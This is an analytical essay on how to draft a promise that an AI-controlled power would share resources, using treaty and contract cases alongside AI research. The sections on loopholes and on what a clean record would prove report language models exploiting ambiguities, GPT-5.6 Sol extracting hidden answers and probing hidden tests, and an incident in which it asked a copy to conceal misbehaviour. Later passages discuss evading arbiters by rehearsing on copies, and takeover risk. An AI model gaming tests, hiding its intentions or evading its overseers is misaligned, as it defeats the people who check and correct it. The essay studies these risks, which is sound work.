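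The culvert and Navajo rulings can be reconciled, though not easily. Washington State had built the culverts that blocked the fish, whereas in the Navajo case the Court saw the federal government as having failed to help. Under that distinction, a promisor that poisoned a river would breach its promise, but one that did nothing while the river dried up might not. The distinction would be especially hard to apply to a promisor that controlled nearly everything. If it owned every pump and reservoir, its decision not to open a valve could count as either an act or a failure to help.

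### When the debtor keeps the books

Commercial parties also have to rely on counterparties who control their payment. Hollywood's net-profit contracts are a notorious example. A writer receives a percentage of what remains after the studio deducts its costs, as defined in the contract.

Suppose a film brings a studio $100 million. The studio spent $50 million making it and $20 million advertising it, so $30 million remains. But the contract also lets the studio deduct a 30 percent distribution fee, plus overhead equal to 15 percent of the production cost and 10 percent of the advertising cost. The deductions then total $109.5 million, and the film has lost $9.5 million on paper. The writer's percentage of the profit is worth nothing, even though every figure follows the agreed formula.

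The humorist Art Buchwald sold Paramount Pictures a story outline in 1983. He and his producer, Alain Bernheim, were to receive a share of net profits if the studio used it. In 1988 Paramount released *Coming to America*, which took about $288 million at the box office. Paramount had received around $125 million of that when it reported a deficit of about $18 million under its formula for net profits.

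A California judge ruled in 1990 that Paramount had based the film on Buchwald's outline. He then held that several parts of the formula were unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. They included overhead charges unrelated to the studio's actual overhead costs, and interest on those charges. In 1992 he awarded Buchwald $150,000 and Bernheim $750,000, far less than they had sought. Paramount appealed and later settled.

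The formula was clear, so a reading rule would not have been enough here, and the judge had to refuse to enforce some of the terms. A sharing commitment with a detailed formula would need to let its arbiter do the same, or replace any formula that defeats the stated purpose.

Good faith helped the sellers even less in *Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq North America* (2015). Qinetiq had bought a technology company for $40 million and agreed to pay up to $40 million more if the company's revenue reached a set level, a conditional payment called an earn-out. Qinetiq promised not to divert or defer revenue "with the intent of" reducing that payment. The revenue fell short, and the sellers received no extra payment and sued.

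The Delaware Supreme Court held that the sellers had to show that Qinetiq acted at least partly to reduce the payment, not just that it knew its decisions would have that effect. It also declined to use good faith to add a broader duty, partly because the sellers had asked for one in negotiations and not got it. Promisees can therefore weaken their position by asking for protection and then signing without it. A sharing commitment could prevent this by stating that rejected drafts are not evidence of what the final text means.

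### An arbiter the promisor could not ignore

Buchwald received his award nine years after his contract. The tribes of Washington waited about 120 years for a half share of the fish and more than 160 for a final ruling on the culverts. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on the Robinson treaties 174 years after they were signed. For part of that time, from 1927 to 1951, the promisor had closed the courts to the promisees by making it an offence under Canadian law to raise money for a First Nation's legal claim without the government's permission.

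A promisor whose resources keep doubling can keep its promise and give up very little by delaying, because a fixed debt becomes trivial relative to those resources. Interest at an ordinary rate would hardly change this. The amount owed would have to grow as fast as the promisor's wealth.

Long waits ended in payment only because the promisor obeyed the judges. Washington State tried hard not to obey them. Its own Supreme Court ruled that state agencies had no power to carry out Boldt's division of the catch, and many fishers ignored the division. Boldt took over much of the fishery's management himself. The US Supreme Court later quoted an appeal court's statement that, apart from some desegregation cases, his court had faced "the most concerted official and private efforts to frustrate a decree" of a federal court that century. The state gave way because the federal government was stronger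 and sided with the tribes.

Courts in these cases ordered more demanding remedies when they stood above the promisor. Federal judges gave the tribes a definite percentage and ordered a state to rebuild its roads, and a California court rewrote a studio's formula. When judges ruled on their own national government, those in Canada left the amount largely to the Crown, and those in the United States found no duty to supply water. Judges who depend on the promisor to carry out their orders have a reason to ask for less. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, though, and there are exceptions. In 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million against the federal government for taking the Black Hills from the Sioux.

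Sometimes the stronger party ignored the ruling. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia continued to apply them. In 1838 the army forced the Cherokee west under a treaty that only a small faction had signed, and about 4,000 people died. The stronger party can also change the law. Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa and Comanche could lose no more of their shared reservation unless three-quarters of their adult men consented. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override that requirement.

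A reading rule that takes account of these cases might be:

> Every term shall be read as ordinary people would have understood it at signing, and in a way that serves the purpose stated above. Any doubt shall be resolved in favour of the promisees, and lists are examples only. An independent tribunal may review any of the promisor's decisions, substitute its own, and replace any formula that defeats the purpose. Sums owed shall grow as fast as the promisor's resources, and while any dispute continues, the promisor shall pay what it admits it owes.

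Of the cases above, this rule would probably have made the most difference in *Restoule*, where a tribunal could have set the compensation itself. It would have done the least for the Cherokee, who had already won in court. Before anyone wins control of advanced AI, the promisees would need a tribunal that can enforce its own rulings to avoid the same outcome, whether its members are people or, as Forethought suggests, AI systems.

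## Whether a more capable interpreter reads a promise better or evades it better

An AI tribunal would help the promisees only if a more intelligent reader were also a better one. Greater intelligence helps a promisor understand what the promisees meant, but it also helps the promisor find ways to satisfy the words while giving up less. These abilities overlap, since a tax lawyer can't tell a safe loophole from a risky one without knowing what the legislature wanted to tax.

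A superintelligence would surely understand that people who were promised a share of resources were not hoping for a cloud of cold gas. Whether it uses that understanding to keep the promise or to evade it depends on its goals and on whether anyone can check that it has kept the promise.

### Three promisors with the same text

Suppose that the performance the promisees had in mind costs 100 units, and that other acts also satisfy the words, at costs spread evenly between 0 and 100. A *minimiser* treats only the words as a constraint and performs the cheapest of these acts it can find, so even a perfect understanding of what the promisees meant does not benefit them. The cheapest of *n* such acts costs 100/(*n* + 1) units on average, so a minimiser that finds 9 of them pays about 10 units, and one that finds 999 pays about 0.1.

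A *faithful* promisor wants to keep its word as the promisees meant it. For this promisor, a long list of loopholes shows how delivery could go wrong by accident. A more capable and sincere Russian government might have foreseen that people would sell their vouchers for almost nothing. But where most people had no view, as with digital copies, even a capable and faithful promisor would have no understanding to uncover and would have to decide for them.

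A *supervised* promisor is a minimiser whose performance counts only if an arbiter of similar ability accepts it. Suppose the arbiter should reject every act that gives up little, but wrongly accepts each one with an independent probability of 1 percent.

| Cheap acts the promisor finds | Cost to a minimiser without an arbiter | Chance that the arbiter would miss at least one | Miss rate that would keep this chance at 10% |
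|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 units | 9% | 1.2% |
| 99 | 1 unit | 63% | 0.11% |
| 999 | 0.1 units | over 99.99% | 0.011% |

Each time the promisor finds about ten times as many acts, the arbiter has to become about ten times as accurate. If both become more capable, either could gain the advantage. Judging a proposed act is often easier than inventing it, which favours the arbiter. But the arbiter has to close every gap, because the promisor needs only one.

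### When people use loopholes

*Loopholes* (Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, 2025) opens with a story from 1917, when Russian officers ordered a Cossack cavalry unit to block several thousand marching mill workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses across the workers' path, then sat still while the workers ducked under the horses. The researchers found that people exploit loopholes most often when dealing with equals or superiors. They also found that people expect others to exploit loopholes mainly when the two sides' goals conflict and openly refusing would have bad consequences for them.

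A promisor that controls advanced AI has no authority above it, and it can refuse to share if refusing has no bad consequences for it. A promisor is therefore most likely to keep just the letter of its promise when it is slightly restrained. A system that punishes open breach but can't recognise evasion may only push promisors from breach to evasion.

*Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants, found that children start to use loopholes at around five or six, and that they think a loophole will get them into less trouble than disobedience. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found such behaviour common and varied. When one of the researchers told a child to put a tablet down, the child put it down on the table and went on watching the film.

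*Skirting the Sacred* reports an experiment in which 360 participants judged a loophole less harshly than defiance in a neutral setting, but just as harshly when it involved a moral violation. If this holds more generally, a human ruling group that cared about its reputation would gain little by keeping a promise in letter only instead of openly breaking it, provided that everyone saw the promise as a moral commitment. This is a reason to state in the text that the promise is a moral commitment. It's much less clear that a misaligned AI would care how people judged it.

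### Loopholes in tests of AI systems

Experiments show that language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can understand a request and still not honour it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested 14 models. In one scenario, a model held a stock of objects, such as pencils or gold rings, and was told to keep as many as possible but to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them.

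Meta's Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did much the same. Neither gave more when it held 10,000 objects instead of 10, or when the objects were cheap. Yet when the researchers asked separately what the user wanted, both models answered "more than one" every time.

Another scenario used card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", which a player can group in two ways. The researchers swapped the payoffs between otherwise identical games to see whether a model would change its reading to benefit itself. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this more than the other commercial models, though far less than it could have. The same model had given away more than one object in the other test, so its good behaviour with one kind of ambiguity did not reliably predict its behaviour with another.

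A tax version of the game was harder to interpret. Many of the models thought the government would prefer people to pay less tax, sometimes because high rates might reduce revenue, so a low payment wasn't clearly evasion.

Greater ability did not always lead to more evasion. Some models trained to reason at length identified the user's intent perfectly and still gave away several objects. Choi and colleagues also used 36 stories by Bridgers and colleagues about requests from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. People's use of loopholes varies with who is asking, but the models' use did not vary consistently. Research on people may therefore be a poor guide to when an AI would exploit a loophole.

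The researchers gave the models the conflicting goal, so their results show that some models can exploit an ambiguity when they have a reason to, but not that a model would acquire such a reason on its own. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted.

In a more recent test, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks without instructing it to hold anything back. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

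METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment, which resembles keeping a promise in letter only, or uses methods that the task forbids, which is closer to breaking a promise outright. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score it. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

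| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR regards none of these figures as robust, but the spread between them is useful to a drafter. The model's conduct was the same in every row, yet changing the rule for what counts as success changed the result more than twentyfold. METR also believes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so careful drafting probably influences current systems.

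### The case that an AI would not keep its word

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a strange promisor that is neither faithful nor much interested in the wording of its promise. They begin by explaining how human honour evolved. A reputation for keeping promises is valuable among people who will deal with one another again, but its benefits lie far in the future, and evolution could not easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. An instinctive distaste for cheating was simpler, and it sometimes makes people keep a promise that no longer benefits them.

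Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training would happen to produce the same shortcut. Suppose a company trained an AI on many examples of kept deals, and some preference about deals survived as the AI became superintelligent. They expect that preference to resemble promise-keeping only as loosely as ice cream resembles the food that helped our ancestors have children. Such an AI might fill its territory with simple programs that make and keep trivial promises to one another. It would be unlikely to satisfy its preference through free people leading good lives.

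Yudkowsky and Soares also see no practical reason for a superintelligence to keep its promise. Nobody could punish it afterwards, so the only remaining incentive is that people might refuse to release an AI that was going to cheat, and that works only if they can tell which AIs would cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000, the buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. A seller who can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars will offer the broken ones.

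In principle, two parties that could read each other's minds would not have this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, studied programs that could examine each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. People can't read an AI this way, and even if they could, they would also need to read the superintelligence it later became. A weaker AI might sincerely promise to share and still be unable to bind its successor, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

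The argument makes a stronger case that people can't verify an AI's promise than that the AI is almost certain to break it. If people can't tell an AI that will keep its word from one that won't, they shouldn't rely on the promise, whatever the odds that it will be kept. The ice cream comparison gives a reason to expect a trained motive to go wrong somewhere, but not necessarily when the AI has to hand over the share. Yudkowsky and Soares cite European powers that broke treaties once Native American tribes could no longer resist, but acknowledge in their notes that other powers mostly kept theirs. They also assume that nobody is strong enough to punish the superintelligence, but an enforcer built in advance might be.

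### How exact the motive has to be

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is a reply by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published it and spoke only for himself. He grants that AI systems may well have alien motives, but denies that this alone makes disaster the default. He writes about AIs that follow instructions safely, but the argument also applies to promises.

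He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may do the same for the second. The two concepts need to agree only in the dangerous situations that the AI meets. Two honest people also disagree about odd hypotheticals, and we can still trust both with money.

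Much depends on whether the AI uses the concept as a filter or as a target. An AI that tries to produce the most cat-like image possible will exaggerate any error in its concept of a cat, while one that only has to pick out photographs of cats can tolerate some error. Carlsmith thinks good conduct is more like sorting photographs. An honest person rules out dishonest acts and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest act.

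A promise to refrain from something fits this description well. An AI that promised to leave the Earth alone has to reject any plan that involves taking it, and a slightly wrong concept of "taking" might be good enough. A promise to deliver something is harder because the promisor has to choose what to hand over. If it wants to give up as little as possible, it will search for the act that gives up the least and still passes its own filter. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts one act in a million. Someone who picked an act at random would almost never run into the flaw, but a promisor that searched a billion acts would find about a thousand bad ones and could choose whichever gives up the least.

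A strong optimiser finds the closest harmful route that its rules don't block, a danger Carlsmith discusses under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor". A drafter can reduce it by letting an independent trustee choose the assets to be shared, because the promisor then has fewer choices in which to find a loophole. Leaving the Earth and its sunlight to the promisees also helps, because the promisor can keep that promise mostly by not taking them.

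The motive must be strong enough as well as accurate. Carlsmith advises against giving AIs absolute prohibitions, because a system that could never risk a lie might become obsessed with avoiding one. But a motive of limited strength can become too weak as the promisor's resources grow. Suppose a promisor has promised to share one percent of its resources, values every unit equally, and would give up at most 1,000 units to keep its word. When it has 10,000 units, one percent is 100, and it keeps the promise. After four doublings it has 160,000 units, one percent is 1,600, and it breaks the promise. If its values were logarithmic, giving up one percent would be the same sacrifice at any size, so a motive that was strong enough at the start would remain so.

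The reply is weakest for a promisor that has won control, which is the kind a sharing commitment is about. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work they can still check, but by definition nobody restricts a promisor that has won control. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with a great many routes to power might get around even perfectly human principles, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power. His main point against Yudkowsky and Soares, that a motive can be imperfect without failing catastrophically, still stands. But neither side has shown how large the imperfection would be once the AI was in control.

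### What a clean record would prove

Testing can't establish that an AI will always keep its word. If it does so in all of 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand cases of the same kind. But if it then made a million such decisions, it could still break its word hundreds of times.

The phrase "of the same kind" raises the more serious difficulty. No test can give an AI real control of the world's resources and then take it back if the result is bad. Researchers can simulate such a situation, but a capable AI may recognise the simulation. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

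METR took some comfort from how obvious the faults were, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. We would expect a clean record both from a faithful AI and from one that hides its intentions well, and if both would pass a test equally often, we can't learn from a pass which of them we have.

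Some tests are better than others at distinguishing an AI that reads a promise faithfully from one that evades it. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, because such training could teach it to hide its intentions. Carlsmith similarly suggests keeping some tests out of training, so that passing them remains evidence. Researchers could also compare how an AI behaves when it believes someone is watching and when it believes nobody is, although they would have to fool it.

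Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. If an AI exploits the word "some" to keep its pencils, we learn that its understanding of the user did not protect them. A good result mainly supports trusting the same system with similar tasks under similar supervision.

### AI arbiters

If nobody can be sure of the promisor's motives, the parties could rely on a separate interpreter, such as the AI arbiter that Forethought suggests for bets about uploading. They would choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree in advance how to word the question and when to ask it, and require the model to pass tests of fairness, openness and rigour.

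Such an arbiter would have no personal ties to either party, its biases might be easier to audit than a judge's, and it could have a record of answering many similar questions fairly. Carlsmith's argument is more reassuring about arbiters than about promisors, because an arbiter only has to tell good performances of a promise from bad ones, and it saves nothing by accepting one that shares less.

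Forethought notes that the parties would also have to negotiate which model to use as arbiter and what question to ask it. Choosing the model is especially difficult for a sharing commitment. A model that exists when the parties sign could be much less capable than the newest systems by the time the promise comes due. A future model could keep up, but the promisor might be the only party able to build it. The parties could have several rival developers maintain arbiters and improve them in step with the most capable systems, though this would work only while there are still rivals.

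They would also have to decide whether the arbiter follows the letter of a promise or its purpose. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, but sympathy for the defendant, which had influenced the judges, did not. Prompting did not make the model rule more like the judges. The experiment tested precedent against sympathy, not text against purpose, but it suggests that an AI judge may be more formalistic than the people it replaces.

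Training arbiters to agree with one another could make them more literal. In a 2022 study of how people apply rules, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues found that participants who had to match another person's verdict without communicating relied more on a rule's literal meaning. Both people could see the text, but their views of its purpose might differ. If AI arbiters respond the same way, developers who reward consistent verdicts might train them to consistently accept the gas cloud.

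An arbiter that reads for purpose can still miss some evasions, and the harm depends on whether the promisor can find those beforehand. Suppose each evasion would save the promisor 100 units and the arbiter misses one in a hundred. A promisor that has to guess which one will pass gains an average of 1 unit per attempt, so a fine of slightly more than 1 unit for each rejected attempt would deter it. If it can rehearse on a private copy of the arbiter, it will submit only an act that it knows will pass, and fines for rejected attempts won't deter it. GPT-5.6 Sol did a small-scale version of this when it probed its hidden tests.

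Using several arbiters helps only if they make different mistakes. If three arbiters each miss one evasion in a hundred independently, all three will miss the same one only once in a million. But if half of each arbiter's misses come from a weakness that all three share, all three will miss about one evasion in 200, which is still half the rate of a single arbiter. Models trained on much the same text may well share weaknesses.

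An arbiter must also be free to publish an unwelcome verdict. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR needed the company's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. A promisor with that right could suppress any ruling against it that relied on such information.

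The human courts that ruled for the Cherokee show that a correct verdict is worth little unless someone can enforce it. Forethought argues that if great powers built their enforcer together, its motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar arrangement in which two superintelligences supervise the construction of a third and gradually hand power to it. They think this could work because each superintelligence could check the design. For people, checking the design is the same unsolved problem as checking the promisor, but they could at least start before anyone had won.

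Forethought also suggests letting an agreed future model void a deal that was poorly conceived at the time. In a sharing commitment, this would give the promisor a reason to spend years persuading the arbiter that the promise had been rash. A drafter could allow the arbiter to cancel what the promisees owe but never what the promisor owes. The whole arrangement might read:

> At least three AI arbiters, built and maintained independently of the promisor and of one another, shall judge every performance by the purpose of the promise. The promisor shall not possess copies of the arbiters, submit trial performances to them, or have any power over what they publish. A performance counts only if all of them accept it. Each rejection shall cost the promisor more than the evasion could have saved.

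A promisor that had studied enough of the arbiters' rulings could build an imitation of the arbiters and use it to test in advance what they would approve. The promisees might then receive something that every arbiter had approved but that they themselves could see was worthless.

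## Making the promisees' own judgment the test of performance

The simplest remedy is to let the promisees reject anything they can see is worthless. A drafter could do this with a judgment clause:

> Performance counts only if the promisees, informed and uninfluenced, judge it adequate.

The clause doesn't require a theory of welfare or a unit for measuring resources. People would turn down a cloud of cold gas even if no drafter had foreseen that offer. But the clause gives the promisor a reason to influence the judges instead of keeping the promise, so the drafter has to decide whose judgment counts, when they give it and what may happen to them beforehand.

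### Contracts that depend on one side's satisfaction

Ordinary contracts already contain clauses like this. Mattei, a Californian developer, agreed to buy land next to his planned shopping centre from Hopper for $57,500. He had 120 days to complete the purchase, which depended on an estate agent finding leases that satisfied him. Hopper backed out before the time was up. She argued that Mattei had promised nothing, since he could always claim to be dissatisfied, and the trial court agreed. The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958). It held that a buyer with such a clause must judge honestly whether he is satisfied, and that this duty is enough to make his promise a real one.

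The standard courts apply to a buyer's refusal depends on what the buyer is judging. If outsiders can assess it, as they can with commercial quality or whether a machine works, the buyer has to accept whatever would satisfy a reasonable person. Buyers judging a matter of taste or personal judgment can refuse as long as they are honestly dissatisfied. Spence treated leases as a matter of judgment because whether a lease is satisfactory depends on many things, including its length, the rent and the tenant's finances.

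Judge Richard Posner, in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.* (1983), illustrated the difference with pig iron and a portrait. A steel plant can't refuse pig iron for being ugly, but someone who commissions a portrait wants it to please them, not a jury. In that case, General Motors had rejected the aluminium walls of a factory extension because the finish looked uneven from a sharp angle in bright sunlight. The contract made the owner's decision final on "artistic effect". Posner still applied the reasonable-person standard, partly because the building was a factory and the phrase came from a general-purpose form, and the supplier kept its award of the unpaid $23,000. He would have upheld even an unreasonable refusal if the parties had clearly meant to allow one, but he thought a supplier would charge more to accept that risk.

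A sharing commitment covers some things that anyone can test, such as whether water is clean, and others that only the promisee can judge, such as whether her life pleases her. If the text doesn't say which standard applies, the promisor could argue that a reasonable person would be satisfied with a well-equipped enclosure. The drafter should therefore state that a promisee's honest dissatisfaction is enough to show that the promise hasn't been kept, however eccentric her reasons.

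Even honest dissatisfaction does not always justify rejecting performance. Spence cited a rule that the person must be dissatisfied with the performance, not merely with the contract. Promisees who rejected a properly delivered one percent because they now wanted two percent would break that rule.

In both of these cases, the party that had to be satisfied was also the one due to pay, so it stood to keep its money by refusing. Under a sharing commitment, however, the promisor holds the resources, so promisees who refuse an offer go without. The promisor could offer cold gas every year for a century, note each refusal and keep everything. To prevent this, the commitment should require the promisor to transfer the share to the independent trustee on the due date, before the promisees decide whether the transfer settles the debt.

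### Hold-up from either side

Economists use the term "hold-up" for taking advantage of someone who has become dependent on a deal. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Nobody can foresee which impurities in the coal will matter. Ten years later the problem turns out to be ash, and the contract lets the mine supply high-ash coal. The mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because bringing it from elsewhere would be very expensive.

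A veto could put the promisees in the mine's position. Suppose the promisor has 10,000 units, owes 100 and may not use the other 9,900 until the promisees approve its performance. They could demand 5,000 units, and the promisor might do better to hand them over than to wait. If the veto applies only to the 100 units held by the trustee, the promisees can't use it to demand more, because refusing doesn't tie up the other 9,900. A potential promisor would be more willing to sign this version. It would also have less reason to corrupt the judges, because their approval would be worth less to it.

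The promisor can also use delay to pressure the promisees into accepting less than they were promised. If they have ten weeks of food, it could offer a tenth of what it owes and wait for the food to run out. They can keep refusing only if they continue to receive enough to live on during the dispute.

### Asking people now

The most direct version of the clause relies on present consent. The promisor describes what it intends to deliver, and the promisees vote on it. Observers can monitor the vote without knowing philosophy of mind. Most people would vote against being sedated and stored if asked while awake.

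People need to be able to withdraw their consent after the first vote. Otherwise, the promisor could collect 8 billion signatures on the first day and rely on them for a thousand years. Silence also has to count as refusal, or the promisor could record sedated people as satisfied.

The promisor can also influence the result by how it words the question. If it asks people to choose between a gas cloud and nothing, many might take the cloud in case it proves useful, and the promisor could then report overwhelming approval. The ballot should ask whether the offer is what the promisor owes, and the full share should remain due if the answer is no.

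Even with a fair question, people might approve something because an AI argued for it well, as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest. They might also misunderstand what they are getting. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki article from an online forum about rationality and AI, gives an example. Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. Promisees choosing among a hundred lots could easily make the same mistake.

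### Asking what people would want if they knew more

Idealised judgment is meant to solve Fred's problem. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes what a friendly AI should aim for. According to LessWrong, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together and were closer to "the people we wished we were". It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and identify the desires that converge.

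Philosophers and AI researchers call this general approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, tried to make the idea mathematically precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). In outline, the AI's goal is whatever a particular person would eventually write down after deliberating with the help of an enormously powerful computer. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

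The advantage of idealised judgment as a contract term is that the promisor can't meet it just by persuading today's promisees, who might think differently after learning more. But nobody can hold a ballot of idealised people, so the promisor avoids a vote that could go against it. Its easiest way to comply is to publish a calculation showing that the idealised promisees would approve. If living promisees complained, it could say that they had not yet reflected enough.

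A drafter could reduce this risk by using idealised judgment only to block a performance. The promisor would need living promisees to approve the performance, and arbiters to find that better-informed versions of those promisees would not object. The promisor could then never use hypothetical promisees to override a refusal by living ones. The arbiters might still block a performance that the promisees wanted and had thought about carefully.

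### Would a kind helper stop when people object?

Christiano and Soares debated a closely related question online while discussing whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone. Christiano thought that an AI might care very slightly about the preferences of weaker beings that already exist, enough to devote perhaps a trillionth of its resources to them. On Ord's estimates, a trillionth of the reachable stars would still be between 1 billion and 100 billion stars.

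Soares accepted that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent this much on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way, but he thought most ways of satisfying them would be wrong. An AI might just grant wishes, and only the most careful people would survive theirs unharmed. It might judge preferences by what people do, what they say, or opinions they have barely thought about. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

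He doubted that even humans care about other creatures in the way Christiano described. If he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he would rather spend the money helping fish develop into beings that understood friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would also try to teach it about friendship rather than fulfil its wishes.

Christiano disagreed, replying that ordinary kindness means trying something else if the creatures we are trying to help really dislike what we propose. He thought most people would ask first and drop a plan that its beneficiaries considered as bad as murder, though some utilitarians might go ahead with it. Trying to respect someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy too. A helper doesn't need to extrapolate people's volition to learn that they don't want to die.

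Soares answered that he was mainly imagining people who don't object. Their preferences aren't very consistent, and they endorse each step the helper proposes, but they end up somewhere they would not have agreed to go if someone had worked out their extrapolated volition at the start. A helper who gives people power before wisdom can wreck their lives just by doing what they ask. His example was teenagers, who might permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy if they had the power.

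The two men were partly answering different questions. Christiano asked whether an attempt to help would produce something the recipients considered as bad as death, while Soares also asked whether it would go well by their own extrapolated standards. Soares summarised Christiano's case as saying that humans are the only minds of this kind we have seen, and they do care a little about other creatures' preferences, so we might start by giving an AI about a 50 percent chance of doing the same. On this view, further arguments could perhaps lower that to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people alive and warp them. Christiano also saw a serious danger, putting the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent.

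Another participant asked why a helper who was afraid of harming the aliens wouldn't just leave them alone. A volunteer could sensibly do that, but a promisor that just leaves people alone still holds the resources it owes them. Someone else pointed out that an AI that cares slightly about people's preferences might take an equally slight pleasure in having power over them. Christiano agreed that an AI's wishes about people could conflict with their own. Asking the promisees would reveal such a conflict only if they could recognise it and were free to object.

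### Six upgrades

A small calculation can test both positions. Suppose a promisee gives 60 percent of the weight to independence and 40 percent to comfort. The promisor offers her six upgrades, such as an implant that eases pain and a companion who never loses patience. Each upgrade lowers her independence by 10 points, adds some comfort, and shifts 10 percentage points of weight from independence to comfort. The promisor does not lie to her about any upgrade, and she is free to refuse.

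| Upgrade | Comfort gained | Weight on independence when she decides | Net gain as she judges it then | Running total by her original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 50% | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 40% | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 30% | +1.2 | −5.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | +1.2 | −10.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 10% | +0.8 | −15.2 |

She accepts every upgrade, and her approval becomes easier to win. The promisor has to provide 20 points of comfort the first time but only 2 the last time. By her original standards, she ends up 15.2 points worse off.

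If Christiano's kind helper asked her before each upgrade, she would say yes six times. If she had seen the whole table at the start, she would have taken the first upgrade and refused the rest. A helper who cared about her and could see where the upgrades were leading would surely tell her. The series goes wrong only if the helper can't foresee the result or doesn't tell her. A promisor trying to save resources might choose these upgrades because of where they lead, so Soares's worry applies more strongly to such a promisor than to a kind helper.

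A drafter could require the promisor to disclose such forecasts, but the promisor might claim to have none. A stronger rule would allow only reversible upgrades and give people a month without them before each new decision. Once the woman had returned to her original weights, she would see that a third upgrade would leave her worse off than when she started. This rule would protect her even if the promisor never admitted what it foresaw, provided the upgrades really were reversible.

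Judging everything by a person's starting point would go too far, because the same numbers could fit a child who gradually gives up time with her parents for a life of her own. Growing up could pass Soares's standard while the upgrades still failed it, since the standard is based on what she would endorse after her wishes had been extrapolated. But using it would require someone to extrapolate those wishes correctly.

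The example doesn't refute Christiano's narrower claim, because asking people first would still prevent the killing and most of the crude tricks. But people could survive and consent to everything without getting what the promisor owed them.

### Respecting wishes without adopting them

Carlsmith defends a view of niceness close to Christiano's. On his account, a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, so the fact that aliens don't want to die is a reason not to kill them. He rejects the extreme version, in which an agent tries only to satisfy everyone's combined preferences, partly because such an agent would have to give weight to what sadists want.

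Boundaries are a large part of his account. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend most of their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but what people do in their own backyards is usually their own business. Outsiders may step in to prevent serious harm, such as child abuse. A promisor that was nice in this sense could let people make choices it considered bad, and wouldn't need to predict what they would want after a thousand years of reflection.

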